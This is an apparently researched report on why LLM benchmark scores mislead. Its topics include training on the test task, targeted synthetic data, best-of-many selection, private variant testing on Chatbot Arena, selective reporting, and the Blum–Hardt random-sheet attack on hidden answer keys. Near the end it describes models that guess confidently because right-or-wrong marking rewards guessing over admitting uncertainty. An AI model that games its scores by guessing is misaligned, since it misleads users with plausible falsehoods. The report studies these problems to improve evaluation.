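The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved greatly, in many cases from the level of guessing, while the newer ones had improved only a little.

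This is what one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material. To check, the team recreated the advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the team fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions but kept their content. In a cloze test, the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The prompt does not list lettered options. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use this method, while MMLU normally lists the options. The table gives the difference in points between newer and older models at equal compute.

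| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

So the newer models were mostly better at choosing from a list, with no noticeable gain in knowledge. Contamination is also unlikely to explain most of their MMLU lead, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done better on the cloze version too.

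The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the older models may have learned a real skill in school mathematics from the 600,000 training problems, one that the newer models already had. Their equal scores afterwards show that the older models could catch up with relatively little training, but not that the newer models' original lead wasn't real. Anyone who needed a model to solve word problems without further training would have been right to prefer a newer one.

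The same practice also made emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models are large enough, look less sudden. Older models scored close to chance on MMLU until their pretraining reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell to about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times lower. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of operations then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Much of the sudden jump seems to have come from small models' trouble with the test's format.

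All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. The results were similar on five other benchmarks and with 36 instruction-following and chat models.

### The same preparation for every model

If some models have had more practice for a benchmark than others, one remedy is to fine-tune them all on its training split just before the test. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary testing to an exam where some students happen to have taken a course that covered the questions. Fine-tuning all the models is like teaching every student the same course first.

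Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Each time, they used at most 50,000 practice items and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Then they checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average τ rose from 0.52 in ordinary testing to 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of the pairs of models in the same order before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The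 largest outlier in ordinary testing was NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike. They measured each model's perplexity, which indicates how badly it predicts ordinary text, on articles and posts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its benchmark rank afterwards quite well (τ = 0.78), so the shared ranking reflects something already present in the base models. The prediction was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting general text while improving its benchmark scores.

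The rankings may agree largely because they reflect model size. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after equal preparation a single statistical factor, which rises with pretraining computation, accounts for 86% of the variation in scores (70% in ordinary testing). Such agreement is little help in judging which of two similar models is better at mathematics. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement. The team left out six because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than 20% of the models, and most of the rest are multiple-choice tests.

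Unlike an ordinary test, equal preparation measures how well a model performs after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's potential. That helps someone choosing a base model to fine-tune, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the ordinary score. The method also costs more, many benchmarks have no training split, and some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune their models.

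The choice of practice material also strongly affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Two laboratories that both follow the rule of equal preparation could therefore reach different conclusions because they chose different practice material.

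Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no practice data. The model first gets reward training on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then attempts the benchmark's own questions many times and, without using the answer key, earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Training on test questions would be contamination if a developer did it for one model and reported the score, but here every model gets the same treatment. When the researchers trained on only half of MATH-500, models did almost as well on the other half.

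They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the originally published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, nearly all of that lead disappeared. Some of the original gap may come from differences between the harnesses behind the published scores. Still, a reward for agreeing with the majority can only strengthen answers that a model already gives fairly often, so the base model must already have been capable of most of these solutions. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on solutions from a much stronger model and kept a consistent advantage, so the method does not erase every difference between models.

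### Measuring the gain that does not carry over

Train-before-test makes comparisons fairer, but it does not measure how much of a practised model's score would survive on other problems. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduced a measure for this purpose. They trained models of several sizes with and without synthetic (machine-written) data close to a benchmark, and tested them both on the benchmark and on held-out items that require the same capability. Their Inflation Score is the amount by which the extra data widens the gap between the two results:

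Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀),

where B is accuracy on the benchmark, H is accuracy on the held-out items, and the subscripts mark the models trained with (1) and without (0) the extra data. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Training | Benchmark | Held-out items | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 40 | 38 | 2 | – |
| Problems that resemble the benchmark | 60 | 45 | 15 | 13 |
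| A wide range of mathematics | 52 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The targeted problems add 20 points to the benchmark score, but only 7 of those points carry over. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would choose the targeted problems, although the wider material produces a model that is better at mathematics.

Subtracting the original gap accounts for one set of items being somewhat harder than the other, but the result still depends heavily on which items are held out. For the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the Inflation Score would be close to zero if the held-out set were the unseen mysteries and about 22 if it were TrueDetective, which did not show the same gain.

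Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data similar to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself. A developer who removes every test item from the training data may therefore still publish a misleading score.

To find out what the models had learned, the team wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the story. For example, a rewrite might replace the robe and its bolts of fiber with a machine that uses 2 drums of oil and half as much solvent. A model that had learned general arithmetic, or even just a set of solution templates, should still be able to solve these problems. The models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on them, so at least part of what they had learned depended on the kind of story. The unfamiliar setting may also make the problems harder for any model,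 so measuring the size of that part requires a comparison with the drop in a model that wasn't trained on benchmark-like data.

The paper's title refers to this unevenness: performance has spikes where the training data was concentrated.

### Detecting targeted training

Searching for similar meanings does not reliably find the training data responsible for a gain. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) divided text generated by a Qwen model according to whether its highest cosine similarity to any GSM8K item was above or below 0.35, then trained a separate model on each part. Both models improved on GSM8K by nearly the same amount. An embedding filter set at 0.35 would therefore have removed the similar texts without removing the gain. The result also means that a higher GSM8K score after training on synthetic text is not enough to show targeting.

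Thankaraj and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. Two examples about different things can have similar gradients because they teach the model to do the same kind of task. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), the researchers ran each example through a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and computed the gradient of its next-token loss. They then compressed the gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves angles, and took the cosine between the compressed gradients.

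Thankaraj and colleagues compared questions and documents generated from two sources, reading-comprehension texts and medical records. Questions from one source had a similarity of at least 0.94 to questions from the other, but no more than 0.26 to documents from their own source. The measure evidently responds more to the type of task than to the subject. This would help it find practice problems set in unfamiliar stories, but it could also raise false alarms about ordinary exercises. The researchers report that the measure beats embedding-based detection but is imperfect.

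They also audited 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. This suggests that the problem also occurs in released models. The audit is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are, because released models rarely have a counterpart trained without the suspect data, and a model can score differently on two sets of problems for other reasons.

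Outsiders can sometimes test whether a company has targeted a well-known test item by comparing results on it with results on similar, less known ones. The programmer Simon Willison asks each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the request has become so well known that people suspect companies of training for it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven leading models draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, and a language model graded the 1,008 drawings. The models were no better at pelicans on bicycles than at the other combinations, even after an adjustment for difficulty, and the scenes did not look memorized. This is decent evidence against training on that one request. The comparison could not detect training on drawings of animals on vehicles in general, because that would have improved the other drawings too.

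### Is practice legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers did not ban the practice afterwards, and it became a normal part of preparation. By analogy, a model that has practised multiple-choice questions has not cheated, but it is a mistake to compare it with a model that has not practised them. They also argue that a ban would be futile because nobody can reliably detect what a model trained on. However, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who worked on both the test-task and the train-before-test studies, believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

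The cloze experiment supports them on one important point, that older models knew more than their multiple-choice scores suggested. Practice would therefore have made MMLU a better test of their knowledge. Wang and Heckel found something similar with MIMIC-CDM, a clinical diagnosis benchmark, on which base models did poorly when tested directly but were about as accurate as doctors after preparation.

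People care about GSM8K mainly for what it suggests about problems outside it. A benchmark is a sample of a wider ability, and practice aimed at the sample can raise scores on it without improving the rest of that ability. Factory-GSM is the most direct evidence for this, because it changes the stories and keeps the mathematics. The *FLAMES* result suggests the opposite. The two results are compatible if the effect of practice depends on how varied it is. *FLAMES* found that, for a fixed budget, covering more problems mattered more than keeping only those with reliable solutions.

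*Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that data aligned with benchmarks produces narrow gains, but its controlled experiments support this only weakly. The researchers trained language models with about 0.6 billion parameters on varied text, heavily repeated text, or text rewritten into more common words and forms. In the last two cases, they returned to varied text halfway through. None of the text imitated a particular benchmark, and they compared the models by statistical properties of their weights. By one such measure, 78.6% of the weight matrices were in the healthy range after varied text, 81.3% after repeated text and 77.2% after rewritten text. It is hard to conclude much about capability from such small differences.

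Equal preparation does not answer the objection either. Train-before-test prepares models for GSM8K with GSM8K problems and for MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, with MathQA problems, but it does not test whether practice for one helps with the other. If practice raised every model's GSM8K score by 15 points and helped with nothing else, the ranking would be fair, but every score would overstate mathematical ability by 15 points. A developer choosing a base model to adapt could still use the ranking. Somebody who wants to know whether models can be trusted with unfamiliar calculations would learn more by giving them all the same GSM8K practice and then testing them on Factory-GSM.

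## Does repeated testing and selective reporting inflate scores?

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result will usually report too high a score, even if no version was trained on anything resembling the test. The best score is partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new questions. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report and how to run them, which raises similar problems.

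### The best of many versions

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model would get 70% of such items right in the long run. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high. But if a developer tests 20 equally good versions with independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or nearly 74%. Reporting only that score would overstate the model's accuracy by nearly 4 points on average.

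The real figure is usually smaller because all the versions take the same test. If the test happens to contain many easy items, every score goes up together, and this shared luck has no effect on which version wins. Only the items that some versions get right and others get wrong can separate them. For equally good versions, the expected inflation is roughly

c × √(d/2n),

where n is the number of items, d is the share of items on which two versions differ (one right, one wrong), and c is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve, k being the number of versions. With independent errors and 70% accuracy, d is 42%.

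| Versions tested | c | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation if versions agree on 85% of items | Inflation if they agree on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Different models tend to get the same test items right and wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Versions of one language model that differ only in their last stage of training probably agree even more.

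If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest score also tends to pick a better model, so some of the gain is real. If their true accuracies have a spread of 2 points, the same as the chance error, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is luck. A developer can estimate how much by testing the winner once on new items.

### Versions designed in response to earlier scores

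The table assumes that the developer had all the versions ready before scoring any of them. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that grows roughly as √((log k)/n). With 500 items, the margin is 8.2 points for 20 versions and 10.3 points for 1,000, so testing 50 times as many versions widens it by only a quarter. These margins are larger than the table's figures because they cover unlucky cases as well as the average one.

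Developers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next, which is called adaptive testing. The worst-case error then grows as √(k/n), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how this could happen with an attack on a contest that hides its answer key but reports exact scores:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
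3. Answer each item by majority vote among the sheets kept.

Each of these sheets is right slightly more often than wrong on this test, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 500 yes-or-no items and 500 random sheets, the best single sheet would score about 57%, but the majority vote would score about 71%. On new items the vote would be right half the time, because the answers are random. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the contest platform Kaggle did at the time, makes no practical difference.

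No serious developer builds a model this way, but ordinary development includes milder versions of the procedure. For example, a team might keep the training changes that raised a benchmark score and combine them in the next model.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organizer publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a participant whose best score is 70% would still see 70% after submitting a version that scored 70.6%, but would see 71% after one that scored 71.3%. The published score can therefore change at most about 100 times, however many versions the participant submits, and each change reveals only a little about the answer key. The Ladder's error grows at most roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number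 of submissions and n is the number of test examples, even if a participant is trying to exploit it.

Since a suitable margin is hard to guess, another version of the Ladder sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the random-sheet attack produced a large false improvement under Kaggle's rules and only a small one under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions using the Ladder, and the top ten hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small tests.

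The reusable holdout, introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), lets researchers do whatever they like with the training data but reach the held-out items only through an algorithm. In one form, the algorithm takes the same measurement on the training data and the held-out items. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out items. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The protection eventually runs out, but only failures to generalize use it up. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows as the square of the number of held-out items.

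Both methods need an organizer who keeps the answers hidden and controls every test. Neither can protect a public benchmark, because any developer can download it and run it privately as often as they like.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost ten years, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check this. They drew 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them.

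Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test. Each model's drop is the sum of the effects of overfitting to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the tests, and chance. Chance accounts for only about a point on a test of 10,000 pictures.

To separate overfitting from difficulty, the team compared older and newer models. The newer models' scores fell less on the new tests, whereas overfitting should have made them fall further, because researchers had developed these models after many more rounds of testing. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the rankings barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model led VGG, a well-known older model, by 5.4 points on the old test (98.4% to 93.0%) and by 10.6 on the new one (95.5% to 84.9%).

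The new pictures were probably just harder. For ImageNet, paid workers had looked at grids of pictures and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets that differed in the average share of workers who had selected each picture. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when that share was 73%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. All the pictures in these sets had correct labels, but a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include changed the average score by 14 points. The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

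Kaggle contests offer a more direct comparison. Participants see public scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the organizers use another part, once, for the final ranking. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform, also found that the two scores generally move in parallel, though with exceptions. One exception was a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in that contest that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public ranking, but finished eighth in the final one.

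Researchers have offered several explanations for why reusing tests did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder unintentionally. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. By the standard calculation, a test with 50,000 pictures, like ImageNet's, can score about 257,000 models fixed in advance with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Ordinary training also produces only a narrow range of the models possible in principle. In addition, a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit than a yes-or-no test. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which matters most.

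The results are reassuring about reuse itself, but less so about language-model benchmarks, many of which are far smaller. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the score from one run of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging many runs removes the random variation between runs, but the score still depends on which 30 problems are on the test. Developers may also have trained their models on the test items, which would separately inflate scores.

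### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, tests models on requests typed by its users instead of a fixed set of questions. Two anonymous models answer each request, and the user votes for the better answer. A statistical procedure called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

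*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many private variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

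They also tried the strategy themselves. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In the paper's simulations, the gain was about 100 points from 10 variants according to its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants according to its main text.

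LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that this gain shrinks as new users vote. It also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. A separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes chance errors with real differences between variants, and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a provider find its best model.

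The operators' estimate of how much luck inflates the best score is about right. After 3,000 evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The margins of error in the Aya experiment were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. That is enough to move a model past several others in a crowded ranking, but it is far less than 100 points.

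However, a provider that can test 27 variants can also find the one that voters like best, while a laboratory with a single entry has to guess what they will like. This advantage would persist in new votes, because Arena voters do prefer the chosen variant. But that variant need not be better at other tasks, since voters can prefer an answer for its style or length.

Private testing also gives a company more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In the team's fine-tuning experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by a language model, so the result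 may not apply to human votes.

The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Its May 2025 policy says this explicitly. If a provider tests more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena now marks the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score. But LMArena did not adopt the paper's main recommendations, to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

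### A score from a different model

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because it did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get. More votes for the special version would have made its score more precise, but they would not have measured the model available to users.

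*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose a company has three versions of a model, each scoring 80% on a different one of three benchmarks and 70% on the other two. By reporting only the best score on each benchmark, the company can present three genuine scores of 80% as one model's results, even though each version averages about 73%.

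### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Leaving out unfavourable benchmarks has a similar effect to leaving out unfavourable versions. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 70% on 20 benchmarks of 500 items each, with independent errors. If one developer publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model compares best, that model will appear to lead by about 3.5 points on average.

Developers can choose which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, was highlighted for 46.8% of the models. Developers had created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks that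 they used on their own models. Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding.

This makes models hard to compare, but it is not evidence that developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues looked at public announcements and left out the longer technical documents, where other scores may appear. Developers may also omit a benchmark for innocent reasons. The top models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on it. The paper adds that cost or marketing strategy could also explain a missing score.

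Omissions are more informative when developers leave out a whole kind of ability. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked four developers' main results tables for seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information from anywhere in a very long text. The tables included none of the 28 possible scores for these benchmarks, but 20 of the 28 for seven benchmarks of coding and agent tasks. Readers of those tables would learn nothing about a weakness that could affect anyone who gives the models long documents.

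### Rerunning developers' own scores

If developers often exaggerated the scores they do publish, outsiders should get lower results when they repeat the tests. The research group Epoch AI tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
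|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The published score is higher for six of the other seven models, and published scores average 1.1 points higher across all seven, which could easily be due to chance. With standard errors this large, the comparison would reliably detect only exaggerations of well over five points in a single model's score.

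Epoch AI's rerun is good evidence against large misreporting on GPQA Diamond, though it covers one benchmark and one model per developer. It is not evidence against overfitting, because it used the same questions as the developers. A model that had memorized some answers, or had been selected because these particular questions suited it, would do just as well in the rerun.

### Undisclosed settings

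Scores also depend on the harness, and developers often say little about theirs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes another analysis by Epoch AI, in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration. The effect was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the part of the harness that gives the model its tools for repairing software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that runs an open-weight model can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others, because of faults such as cut-off answers.

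Leaving out even a few tasks can also change a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

A developer that tries several harnesses and reports the best result is again choosing the best of many. Some of the gain may be useful, since customers can often use the better harness too. But the comparison is unfair if the developer tunes the harness for its own model and copies older scores for its rivals. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that the results tables for several models launched in September 2026 combined scores from different sources in this way. Claude Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, was 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables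 but 68.3% in Meta's.

Marie found an even wider gap on AutomationBench. Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 scored higher in both tables, but someone who compared its score in Anthropic's table with GPT-5.6 Sol's in Meta's would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was better by almost 20 points.

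## How does a biased benchmark pass its bias on to models?

A benchmark's bias can reach a model in three ways. Developers may train on examples that resemble the benchmark's items and have the same faults. They may reward the model during post-training with the same kind of grader that scores the benchmark. Or they may use the benchmark score only to choose between training recipes, which can pass on a bias even if nothing from the benchmark enters the training data.

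People often conflate three claims: that a grader has a bias, that it gives higher scores to models that share the bias, and that training or selection with it caused models to acquire the bias. Establishing the last claim requires an experiment that changes only the training or selection. Researchers have run such experiments for guessing and for long answers. For several other suspected biases, there is good evidence about the grader but very little about whether using it caused the bias in models.

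### What selection by score favours

Suppose that each candidate model's score is C + F, where C is its capability and F is a side-feature that the grader happens to reward, such as longer answers. If C and F are independent and follow normal distributions across the candidates, a candidate that beats the average score by g points will on average owe

g × Var(F)/(Var(C) + Var(F))

of those points to the side-feature. The share depends only on how much the candidates differ in each respect. Here is what a developer could expect from picking the best of 20 candidates when F has a standard deviation of 1 point.

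| | Capability varies by 2 points | Capability varies by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead over the average candidate | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Part due to capability | 3.3 (80%) | 0.4 (20%) |
| Part due to the side-feature | 0.8 (20%) | 1.7 (80%) |

So a bias that does little harm while candidates differ widely in ability can largely determine which one is chosen once they are nearly equal. If more of the side-feature also tends to mean less capability, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, the expected capability gain in the right-hand column falls to zero.

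A side-feature can build up over repeated rounds because, unlike luck, it stays with the model on the next test. If a team started each round from the previous round's winner and always had equally varied candidates, ten rounds of the right-hand case would add about 17 points of side-feature and 4 points of capability.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests, but under its grading instructions "I don't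 know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Take a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect 10 more right answers and 30 errors, for a score of 70. The researchers propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state. A model with probability q of being right can then expect

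q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so answering pays only if q is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Score if it abstains on 40 | Expected score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

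In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether biased marking changes which model looks best. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini higher by nearly five points, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt explained the marking and told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%. In an earlier run, reported in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini was also ahead on accuracy, by two points, but it got 75% of questions wrong, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini.

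The 2026 article also tested a remedy for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| | Accuracy without the check | With it | Right minus wrong, without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if choosing by accuracy, but adopt it for all four if subtracting a point per error. This is direct evidence that ordinary marking favours models that guess. When the prompts stated the marking rule, the remedy improved both kinds of score. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because in the version without penalties the researchers replaced the check with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

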